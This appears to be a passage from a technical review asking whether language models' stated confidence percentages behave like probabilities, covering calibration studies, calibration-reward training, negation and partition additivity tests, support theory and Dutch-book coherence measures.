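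How closely a model's stated percentage matches its accuracy depends on the questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a quiz about reading charts, then harder questions about financial documents. On the quiz, both models were right 97.1% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% on average, which is almost perfect calibration, and Fable 5 stated 89.3%, which is underconfident. On the documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 82.9%, but it stated 98.5% on average and gave all 123 of its answers 90% or higher. Fable 5's accuracy fell to 89.4%, close to its average stated percentage of about 92%. So Fable 5 looks better calibrated than GPT-5.6 Sol on documents and worse on charts, although both models' average stated percentages rose by less than three points when the task became harder.

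The document results probably exaggerate the overconfidence. An audit found that the automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as an unexpected date style. Sánchez found many confident wrong answers under every scoring method, but their share varied by method.

The largest gap between forecasts and results in a recent model comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state the chance for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly formulated, 87 remained. The average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting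 50% for every problem.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's choice of problems cannot explain the gap, because calibrated forecasts of 50% or more would still come true at least half the time. The forecasts were somewhat useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 23.5% of the problems it rated at 75% or higher and 7.1% of the rest. Several of the solved problems were closely related, so these figures rest on fewer than nine independent successes. A forecast of whether the model will solve a problem might also behave differently from a judgment about an answer it has already given.

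Small models can be further off on ordinary questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. The models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On easier tests, the stated percentages were often about as well calibrated as the token probabilities, or better.

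### A few favourite numbers

Models use few of the 101 whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence in answers to three sets of questions. Each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often, and 85% of the answers it gave that score were right.

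People also round their probabilities, so a model's percentages could still be probabilities even if they are often multiples of five. But rounding to the nearest five moves a number by at most two and a half points, so it cannot turn 85 into 95 or 79 into 100.

Dai and Wang also changed the ends of the scale. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 means no confidence, a 90 is three-quarters of the way up, equivalent to a 75 on the ordinary scale. A model that treated the number as a position between the two ends would adjust, but the models mostly kept to values near the top. They also still preferred round numbers on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73. This suggests that the number depends partly on a habit of writing certain numerals after a request for confidence. However, the prompt described the ends of the scale as "no confidence" and "absolute certainty" and did not ask for a probability,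 so a model that answered with a support score would have been following the instructions.

### Does the number count the model's own answers?

The stated percentage is hard to interpret literally as the share of the model's own samples that give the same answer, because the shares of different answers cannot total more than 100%. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) cites earlier work in which a model could give one answer at 100% and then, when sampled again on the same question, a different answer at 95%.

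Podolak and Verma test a looser version, in which a model has no internal estimate to report and gets a useful number only by writing out alternatives before it answers. They gave 270 questions to DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model, and cut off its reasoning at a set length. If the model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

With no reasoning, the stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.56 for separating right answers from wrong ones. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80. The average percentage stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, which could explain part of the AUROC gain. But on factual questions, the AUROC improved with longer reasoning even though accuracy did not.

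The comparison was with semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's samples disagree. Researchers draw several answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate $-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$, where $q_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. With ten samples, the result is 0 if they all agree and about 0.90 if they split into groups of six, three and one. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 over the whole set and 0.89 on factual questions. The model's stated percentages reached 0.72 overall and 0.84 on factual questions when it spent about as many tokens on reasoning as the ten samples used.

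Podolak and Verma then showed DeepSeek's reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which estimated how likely DeepSeek was to give each answer mentioned in it. With the longest reasoning, the uncertainty in these estimates predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own percentages. Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no directly accessible measure of its uncertainty and that the useful information is in the reasoning text.

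The experiment shows that reasoning improves the ranking, but the stronger conclusion is doubtful for two reasons. The rank correlation between the outside reader's uncertainty and DeepSeek's percentages was only 0.57, so the two often differed even though they were equally useful. And a model that states a poor number when it answers immediately might still have better information that its number doesn't reflect. Cacioli found this in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Its stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.554, but a probe trained on its internal activations reached up to 0.837 without any extra reasoning or sampling.

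Cacioli tried to train that model to state something close to its own consistency. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target, from 5% if none were correct to 95% if all ten were. Ten identical wrong answers would get 5%, so the targets measure correctness rather than agreement. Cacioli registered in advance a plan to train only on questions for which the most common answer was correct. This training failed, lowering the AUROC on new questions from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy by 7.6 points. Almost all the remaining targets were high, so the model had hardly any examples of when to state a low number.

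In a rerun that was not part of the registered plan, Cacioli kept all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions as a control, it was only 0.501, so the gain did not come merely from practice at the format. But the model now wrote either 5% or 95% almost every time, partly because most of the targets were also extreme. On 85% of the questions, the model had been correct either every time or never. The answers marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time. After training, the percentages therefore separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but both were too extreme.

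### Training with a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability minimises the expected penalty. The Brier penalty $(c-z)^2$ is proper. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the reward that Wang and colleagues examine, $R = z - (c-z)^2$, as part of a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

The reward has to encourage right answers as well as accurate percentages. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected reward under the Brier penalty is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues point out that not every proper scoring rule has this property. With the log score, the penalty for stating a probability $c$ is $-\ln c$ if the answer is right and $-\ln(1-c)$ if it is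 wrong. If the model states 60% for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, it gets an average of 0.60 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.67, for a total of −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer marked 0% gets a total of 0, which is higher. Under the Brier penalty, the 60% answer averages 0.36 and the deliberately wrong one still gets 0.

Some rewards in use are not proper. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives the example of a reward based on the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. With plain right-or-wrong outcomes instead of the smoothed measure, this kind of reward would teach a model to exaggerate. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% gives an average absolute difference of 0.48, but stating 100% gives 0.40.

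The RLCR reward also has an interpretation in terms of decisions, which *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) derives. Suppose someone accepts an answer whenever $c$ is at least some threshold $t$, and then gains $1-t$ if it is right and loses $t$ if it is wrong. This is the same as paying $t$ dollars for a ticket that is worth $1 if the answer is right. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the gain is

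$$\int_0^c (z-t)\,dt = cz - \frac{c^2}{2},$$

and twice this is $2cz - c^2$, which equals $R$ because $z^2 = z$. The training therefore favours numbers that would serve a buyer well as a maximum price.

In practice, the reward might not change the model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several lightly tuned attempts to train Qwen3-14B with this kind of reward. In the longest, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. This result would fit Wang and colleagues' explanation that a model learns only from the values it already writes.

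If the training did work, it would give us a much better reason than the percent sign to treat the number as a probability. The model would write 60% because numbers near 60% had scored best for answers of that kind. But we can also fit a weather formula to past rainfall until its outputs are calibrated, and nobody thinks the formula believes that it will rain. The reward also scores only the percentage for the answer the model gives, not the percentages it would give for a rival answer or for the denial of its own, so it doesn't directly train the model to keep those percentages consistent. Damani and colleagues therefore test separately whether the training makes a model's predictions more coherent.

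### Why calibration cannot decide the question

Perfect calibration is compatible with an endorsement score. The smudged ward letter described earlier could equally well be A, B or C. Someone might answer 50% to each of six claims: that the ward is A, that it is B, that it is C, and the denial of each. Whichever ward is correct, one of the three labels and two of the three denials are true, so half the claims are true and the calibration is perfect. Yet the percentages for the three labels sum to 150% instead of 100%, as the two-sided agreement scale predicts.

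An experimenter who scored the labels separately from the denials would notice a problem, because only a third of the labels are true. Someone who treated the numbers as probabilities would also get a better Brier score. Answering 50% for each of the three labels gives squared errors that total 0.75, or 0.25 per label, whichever ward is correct, while answering 1/3 for each gives a total of about 0.67. But a Brier score of 0.25 does not by itself show that the answers are incoherent, because someone who says 50% about each of many unrelated coin tosses gets the same score without making a mistake.

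A user can also calibrate a model's percentages afterwards. If we replaced "95%" with "77%" and "5%" with "22%" in the output of Cacioli's retrained model, its percentages on those test questions would be almost perfectly calibrated, without any change inside the model. The same kind of conversion table would work for any score, including one that everyone agreed was a mark of endorsement.

Poor calibration doesn't show that the percentage is a strength-of-endorsement score, either. Someone who is right about only 80% of the things they are 95% sure of is overconfident, but still has degrees of belief. GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% on financial documents could be a mistaken degree of belief or a habitual mark of approval, and we can't determine which by counting its errors.

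*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents CoherenceBench, a set of tests that directly measure what calibration leaves out. For 1,500 difficult factual questions, Matta and colleagues drew 16 answers from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and asked after each answer for the probability that it was correct. They then grouped the answers by meaning, averaged the percentages within each group, and added up the averages. At most one of the competing answers can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. On average it differed from 100% by 505.5 percentage points. A total can fall short by at most 100 points, so the average total must have been more than 400%. This also rules out the literal agreement reading for this model, since the shares of samples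 in each group would sum to 100%.

The test is flawed because it treats a total below 1 as an error, even though the right answer might not be among the samples. Llama-3.2-3B had a calibration error of 0.000 and a total that differed from 1 by exactly 1.000. Presumably it stated 0% for every answer and got every one wrong, which is coherent.

Matta and colleagues report in their abstract that common interventions reduce calibration error but leave violations of the probability rules unchanged. Their detailed results are more mixed, and they measure confidence by agreement between samples, not by stated percentages. Under the product rule, confidence in the whole answer to a two-step question should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step given the first. When Llama-3-8B reasoned step by step, its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212 and its average departure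 from the product rule fell from 0.244 to 0.144. In a comparison of two 70-billion-parameter models, the one with additional training on human ratings had a lower calibration error (0.325 against 0.365) but departed from the product rule by 15% more. "Unchanged" is therefore too strong, but lower calibration error is not a reliable sign that a model follows the probability rules more closely.

High stated percentages can also make a model look coherent. If answering a whole two-step question correctly requires getting the second step right, confidence in the whole answer should never exceed confidence in the second step. For the Qwen model, confidence measured by agreement between samples broke this rule on 31.0% of questions, while stated percentages broke it on only 4.9%, because nearly all of them were close to 100%. A model that states 100% for everything will always satisfy both this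 rule and the product rule, and will fail only when asked about answers that cannot all be true.

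## Do a claim and its alternatives add up to 100%?

The two simplest tests of additivity use claims that cannot all be true. In the negation test, an experimenter asks a model for the percentage it assigns to a claim and, separately, to the claim's denial. In the partition test, the experimenter asks about three or more claims, exactly one of which is true. In both tests the percentages should sum to 100%, which the experimenter can check without knowing which claim is true.

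### Why three alternatives reveal more than two

In the hospital-ward example, the two-sided agreement scale passed the negation test, but its percentages for the three wards added up to 150%. Only the partition test can show that such a scale doesn't give probabilities.

The total can distinguish a probability from an agreement score only when the model is unsure. With three alternatives, the agreement formula reduces to $2p/(1+p)$ for a claim with probability $p$. If the probabilities are 95%, 2.5% and 2.5%, the agreement scores are about 97%, 5% and 5%, which total only 107%. A model that is nearly always confident will therefore give totals close to 100% on either scale.

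Experimenters usually ask each question in a separate conversation. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that these are separate contexts, so the probability axioms alone do not require the answers to agree. In principle, a model could have a different but coherent set of credences in each conversation. But anyone who takes a stated 70% as the model's credence in a claim assumes that this credence would still have been 70% if the model had been asked about the denial instead, and the negation test checks that assumption.

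### What people do

Human judgments pass the negation test more easily than the partition test. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in *Support Theory* (1994). According to their theory, people compare how strongly the evidence supports two descriptions. If $s(A)$ is the support for $A$, the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

The judged probability of $B$ rather than $A$ has the same denominator, so the two probabilities sum to 1 whatever the support values are. A person could therefore pass the negation test even if the underlying quantity were support, not probability.

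With three wards, the rival to "the ward is A" is "the ward is not A". This description covers both B and C, but people don't fully bring both to mind, so it gets less support than B and C would get if they were judged one at a time. If $w$ is the fraction of that support which survives, the judged probability of A is

$$\frac{s(A)}{s(A) + w\,[s(B) + s(C)]}.$$

If the wards have equal support, each gets 1/3 when $w$ is 1 and 1/2 when $w$ is 1/2. The agreement scale also gives each ward 1/2. Its formula is a special case of support theory that compares each claim's support with the average support for its alternatives instead of the sum.

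People's probabilities for a set of competing claims can add up to far more than 100%. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) told 115 students and staff at Stanford that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences and had taken a certain course. They asked for the probability of each major, and explained in the instructions that giving 35% to one major leaves 65% for the others. Only seven people gave answers totalling 100% or less. The average total was 218% when the course was statistics, 196% for Western civilisation, 161% for French literature and 142% for physics.

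The totals were higher for statistics and Western civilisation, which another group had rated as more closely related to all four majors than French literature and physics were. So evidence that fitted every alternative raised the total. This cannot happen with probabilities, because one can rise only if another falls. Such a rise is good evidence of a support score, and an experimenter could look for the same effect in a language model.

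Naming the alternatives lowered the totals in all six versions of the task, but never to 100%. When Koehler and colleagues asked about economics "rather than Political Science, Psychology, or Sociology" instead of "rather than another social science", the total for one student fell from 148% to 134%.

### Ten linked questions

Li and colleagues applied both tests to models, using the ten linked questions described earlier. They used 160 items with three possible labels each. In 100 items, the labels indicate whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, the labels indicate whether passages from a medical paper support answering a research question with yes, no or neither. Each item has one negation pair per label, which makes 480 pairs in total.

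The experiment compares three readouts, and only one is a stated percentage. Jev writes no text, so its readout is not one. The other two come from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model run with its reasoning switched off. Li and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the first token of the model's reply. They also asked the model to write a probability for "yes" and one for "no", and rescaled the two to sum to 1. This rescaling applies within a single reply, so the probabilities of "yes" for "is the label X?" and "is the label not X?" need not sum to 1.

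In the table, the gap is the distance between a pair's total and 1, and "yes" means a probability above 0.5.

| Readout | Average gap | Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both | Average total for three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, direct probability | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 | about 1.03 |

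Qwen3.8-27B rejects both a label and its negation in 196 pairs when judged by its first-token probabilities, but more often makes the opposite error, accepting both, when judged by its stated probabilities. The incoherence therefore depends partly on how the probability is measured, and a failure in token probabilities is weak evidence about stated percentages.

Li and colleagues checked whether three other factors could explain why Jev looked more coherent than Qwen's first-token readout:

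- **Noise.** Jev gives slightly different answers to identical requests, so Li and colleagues asked it everything twice. From the differences, they estimated that a coherent system with the same noise would show an average gap of 0.013. Jev's gap was about five times that, and averaging the two answers only lowered it from 0.064 to 0.063.
- **Confidence.** A system that answers near 0 or 1 has less room to be slightly wrong. On the 253 pairs where both systems gave a label similar probabilities, the gap was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen.
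- **Double negation.** "Not contradiction" and "not negative" are double negatives, which a model might misread. Without those labels, Jev's gap was 0.057 and Qwen's rose to 0.385.

Jev's advantage therefore seems real, but we can learn little about stated percentages from these checks. Li and colleagues collected those percentages only once, at temperature zero, so we have no estimate of their noise.

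The partition result for the stated probabilities is also less reassuring than it looks, because two opposite errors nearly cancel. The average for a single label was 0.009 above the required 1/3, which gives a total of 1.03. The same calculation gives about 0.91 for the sentence pairs and 1.22 for the medical questions. A total of 0.91 is evidence against a pure agreement scale, on which the total is never below 1. But 70% of the stated answers were either 5% or 95%, and the partition test can barely distinguish the two readings when the answers are that extreme.

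Even so, 1.03 is far below the total in CoherenceBench, where another Qwen model gave its own competing answers percentages that added up to more than 400%. Li and colleagues named all three labels in every question, whereas Matta and colleagues asked about one answer at a time, just after the model had given it. Support theory would predict a higher total from asking about one answer at a time, though differences between the models and tasks could also explain the gap.

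### Could the failures be noise on a real credence?

Small misses in random directions are compatible with a coherent credence, and they shrink when an experimenter averages repeated answers.

If the gaps came from bell-shaped noise in Qwen's stated probabilities, an average gap of 0.122 would mean that about half the pairs were off by more than 0.1, but only 11.9% were. Most pairs added up to nearly 100%, and a few were far off, as when the model gives 95% to both a label and its negation. Skipping the word "not" does not explain this either. Two of the three labels are wrong for every item, so a model that skipped the "not" would mostly answer "no" to both statements, but Qwen answered "yes" to both nearly five times as often as "no" to both. In about a tenth of the pairs, it seems to have agreed with whichever statement it was shown, which is how an endorsement score could behave.

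Older models did worse. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked models to give percentages for claims without a settled answer, such as whether left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ, and for their negations. GPT-4o's totals differed from 100% by more than 5 points for 82 of 100 pairs and by more than 15 points for 46. For the small model Llama 3, about 90% of totals were off by more than 15 points. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step made almost no difference. Random variation between runs is probably not the main cause, because each percentage was the average of five answers, which should have removed much of that variation. A two-sided agreement scale cannot explain these failures either, because a claim and its negation would also add up to 100% on such a scale.

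Noise can also produce errors that don't average out. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

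The results resembled those of earlier experiments on people. Sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms averaged near zero. Those with one extra positive term averaged above zero, and those with two extra averaged higher still. This would happen if each answer were biased slightly upward, because the biases would cancel only when the numbers of positive and negative terms were equal. Larger models had smaller errors.

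Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment. It assumes that a person has a coherent probability $\theta$ for an event but can consult it only by drawing $N$ random samples, as if imagining the event a few times and counting how often it occurs. Because a few samples are unreliable, the person mixes them with a prior expectation centred on 50%, whose strength is $\beta$. The average answer is then

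$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, this is $0.8\,\theta + 0.1$. For three equally likely wards, each claim gets about 0.37 and its denial about 0.63, so the negation test still gives 1, but the three claims total 1.10. With no samples at all, every answer is 0.5 and the three claims total 1.5, the same as on the agreement scale. A speaker can therefore have a coherent credence and still give answers that total more than 1 across a partition, because it can consult that credence only imperfectly.

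We can check this explanation against the results from Li and colleagues. Jev's probability for a single label was 0.047 too high on average. A pull towards 50% would make the combined probability of the other two labels 0.047 too low. When the question named them ("is the label either Y or Z?"), it was 0.043 too low, close to that prediction. But when the question said "not X", Jev's average was 0.007 too high. Jev's answers also barely change between repeats, which is hard to reconcile with a handful of random samples. Qwen's results fit the explanation less well. Its first-token probabilities for three labels total less than 1, and its stated probabilities for "not X" are 0.046 too high on average, whereas the explanation predicts they would be too low.

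Zhu and Griffiths also conjecture that predicting the next word amounts to a similar kind of Bayesian inference, which would explain why language models show the human pattern. Their data do not distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from a rival account in which noise corrupts the samples directly.

### When the sums come out right

Some recent stated percentages are almost perfectly additive. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had each given 78 probabilities shortly before the 2020 presidential election, such as the chance that Donald Trump would win Ohio. GPT-5 answered the same questions 553 times, each time instructed to answer as someone of the same age, sex, education and state as one of the participants.

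The negation test compared "Trump wins Ohio" with "Biden wins Ohio". These aren't strict negations, but no other candidate had a realistic chance. On average, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.248 for people and by 0.00004 for GPT-5. Support theory says that such pairs sum to about 1, and people's sums could still average about 1 if some were too high and others too low. A partition test used the four possible results for each pair of states. The sum of the four probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 1.250 for people and 0.001 for GPT-5.

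GPT-5's knowledge of the actual result does not explain this. Its additivity did not change significantly when Imannezhad and colleagues asked instead about unnamed candidates in 2028.

The order of the questions might explain why GPT-5's percentages for single states added up. GPT-5 could see its seven most recent questions and answers, a limit meant to imitate human working memory. The six questions about single states came first, so whenever GPT-5 gave Biden's chance in Ohio after Trump's, it could still see the earlier answer and subtract it from 100. Imannezhad and colleagues expect the length of this memory to matter little, but they did not vary it.

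The four-way result is stronger evidence that the percentages are probabilities, because an agreement scale would give four evenly matched outcomes 50% each, for a total of 200%. But GPT-5 could also have reached 100% by multiplying. If it put Trump's chances at 60% in one state and 30% in another, multiplying would give the four combined outcomes 18%, 42%, 12% and 28%. The total is 100% whatever the two starting numbers are, even though multiplying gives poor forecasts because election results in different states tend to move together.

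Some evidence suggests that GPT-5's percentages were consistent mainly within each set it gave together. In 18.8% of its judgments about two events together, GPT-5 gave the combination a higher probability than one of the events alone, which violates the rules of probability. People did this in 58.5% of theirs. GPT-5's four percentages for a pair of states nearly always fitted one another, but they did not always fit its earlier percentages for single states, most of which were no longer visible. GPT-5 may have estimated the single states again and got slightly different numbers.

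### Subtracting from 100

People subtract from 100 too, and an experiment has shown that the result can misrepresent how certain they feel. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, described two people to 372 students. Sally was either a politician or a journalist, and her description fitted both jobs well. Pat was either a teacher or a librarian, and his description fitted neither. Half the students chose between betting that Sally was a politician and betting that Pat was a teacher. The others chose between betting that Sally was a journalist and betting that Pat was a librarian.

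If more certainty about one job always meant less certainty about the other, a preference for Sally in one group should be offset by a preference for Pat in the other, and about half of all the bets should go to Sally. Of the students who bet before giving any percentages, 70.4% bet on Sally, compared with only 57.5% of those who gave percentages first.

Windschitl then looked only at students whose percentages summed to exactly 100% for both people. Of those who bet first, 63.6% chose Sally, and of those who gave percentages first, exactly half did. These students could all apply the rule, but their bets followed it only after the request for percentages had made them divide up the scale. Those who bet first seem to have bet on how well each description fitted.

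Language models can learn the same convention from text. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models' numbers for opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" come closer to summing to 100 than people's numbers do. A model that had learned only this convention could write a random number for a claim and then subtract it from 100 for the denial.

The credence reading can still be right if the model uses arithmetic. Someone asked for the chance that it will stay dry may well estimate the chance of rain and subtract. If a model does this in separate conversations and the totals still come to about 100%, it must have reached nearly the same estimate each time, which knowing the rule doesn't guarantee. It therefore matters a great deal whether the model could see its earlier answer. A good negation result from separate conversations shows that the model has a stable number for the claim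 and gives the denial 100% minus that number. Ruling out an agreement scale as well would require the model to pass a partition test in separate conversations on questions where it is unsure. The model would also have to distinguish between items because, as Li and colleagues note, answering 1/3 for every label and 2/3 for every denial satisfies all their checks but gives no information about any item.

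Software can also guarantee the total. Jev's answers to "which label applies?" always sum to 1, though its separate answers about the same labels do not. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, includes a procedure that gives a combined option the sum of its members' probabilities, so the additivity error is zero by construction. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) has the model invent rival answers, asks for its confidence in each, and uses the total to scale down its confidence in the original answer. This can correct for a model that endorses too many answers at once. But if a model gives 90% to St. Louis, 60% to Chicago and 30% to London, dividing each by their total of 180% yields 50%, 33% and 17%, which sum to 100% whether the original numbers were probabilities or endorsement scores.

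## Do many linked percentages fit one probability distribution?

A set of percentages can pass every negation and partition test and still not fit any single probability distribution. Suppose three judges each vote yes or no, and a model states 80% for each of three claims: that the first and second judges vote differently, that the second and third do, and that the first and third do. Any two of these percentages could both be right. But with only two possible votes, at least two judges must agree, so at most two of the three claims can be true. Someone who paid 80 cents per claim for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true would spend $2.40 and collect at most $2.

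We can find this error only by looking at all three numbers together. More generally, we ask whether any single probability distribution fits the whole set of numbers.

### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem about bets that answers this question. It applies to a finite set of events whose logical relations are known. Suppose anyone can buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, each priced at the event's stated probability. Some combination of bets guarantees a profit if and only if no probability distribution fits all the prices.

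If a distribution fits, every ticket is fairly priced under it, so any combination of bets has an average profit of zero and cannot win in every outcome. If no distribution fits, some combination does win in every outcome, and an experimenter can find it by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that this search tests everything the probability axioms imply for the answers collected. If it finds no such combination, no further test of the same answers could show that they are incoherent, though an answer to a new question still could.

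### Arbitrage against forecasts

Arbitrage is a guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) proposed using it to measure how consistent models' forecasts are. They took questions about future events from forecasting websites and news articles, generated logically related questions, and asked a model each one separately. They then checked the answers against ten rules, one at a time. These included negation, the requirement that a paraphrase get the same answer, and the conditional rule that $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$ equals $P(A \text{ and } B)$.

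Their bettor trades in an imaginary market whose prices respond to each trade on a logarithmic scale. If a model gives a claim $p$ and its denial $q$, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

Percentages of 50 and 60 give a profit of 0.010, while 89 and 1 give 0.057, although both totals miss 100 by ten points. The same error gives a larger profit near 0 and 100, where a one-point change represents more evidence. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. By this standard, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from forecasting websites and the paraphrase check on 56%.

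Violations of some rules tracked accuracy more closely than others. On the website questions, the size of a forecaster's violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with its Brier score. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters with larger negation errors tended to be slightly more accurate. A forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to everything. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove violations of one rule, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or follow the other rules better, so passing one check may show only that a forecaster follows that rule.

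### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, apply de Finetti's theorem to a whole set of answers at once. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it does not. A bettor buys $b_i$ tickets on event $i$, with a negative number meaning a sale. The measure of incoherence is

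$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome $j$. The bettor looks for the bets whose lowest profit across all outcomes is highest. The limit of one ticket in total prevents the bettor from multiplying the profit by betting more.

In one case, a model gave probabilities for a stock's return the next day, measured in standard deviations. It stated 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps a third of the 0.0334 difference, or about 0.011.

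The same number also measures how far these three probabilities are from being coherent. The smallest changes that would make them coherent are to raise the first two by 0.011 each, to 0.411 and 0.394, and lower the third by 0.011, to 0.806. Andrews and Sarkar show that the largest guaranteed profit always equals this distance, which is the largest change any percentage needs to reach the nearest coherent set. For the three judges, each 80% would have to fall to about 67%, so the profit and the distance are both 0.133. According to *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), De Bona and Finger had proved a general link between the two kinds of measure in 2015.

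A profit of 0.01 means that we could make the whole set coherent by changing each answer by at most one percentage point.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025. For each pair, they showed the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges give 14 events, counting each range alone and every combination of two or three. They asked the model for the probability of each event in a separate session and required four decimal places.

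This partition test uses separate conversations and questions the model is unsure about, so an agreement scale should do badly on it. For comparison, someone who answered 50% to all 14 questions would score 0.25, because the four single ranges would total 200% and each would have to fall to 25% to bring the total to 100%.

On these questions, the percentages from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, behave like probabilities. Its score averaged 0.002, or about a fifth of a percentage point, and reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. The model was still measurably incoherent, since rounding could account for no more than 0.00005. Fourteen other models were less coherent. The worst was Mistral Small 3.2, whose percentages do not behave like probabilities. Its average score of 0.199 was about a hundred times as large as GPT-OSS-120B's and not far below the score for answering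 50% to every question.

The Brier scores of the 15 models ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, partly because the next day's return is very hard to predict. Someone who assumed that returns follow a bell curve and ignored everything else would expect a score of about 0.205, so the models had little room to differ in accuracy. The two rankings still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

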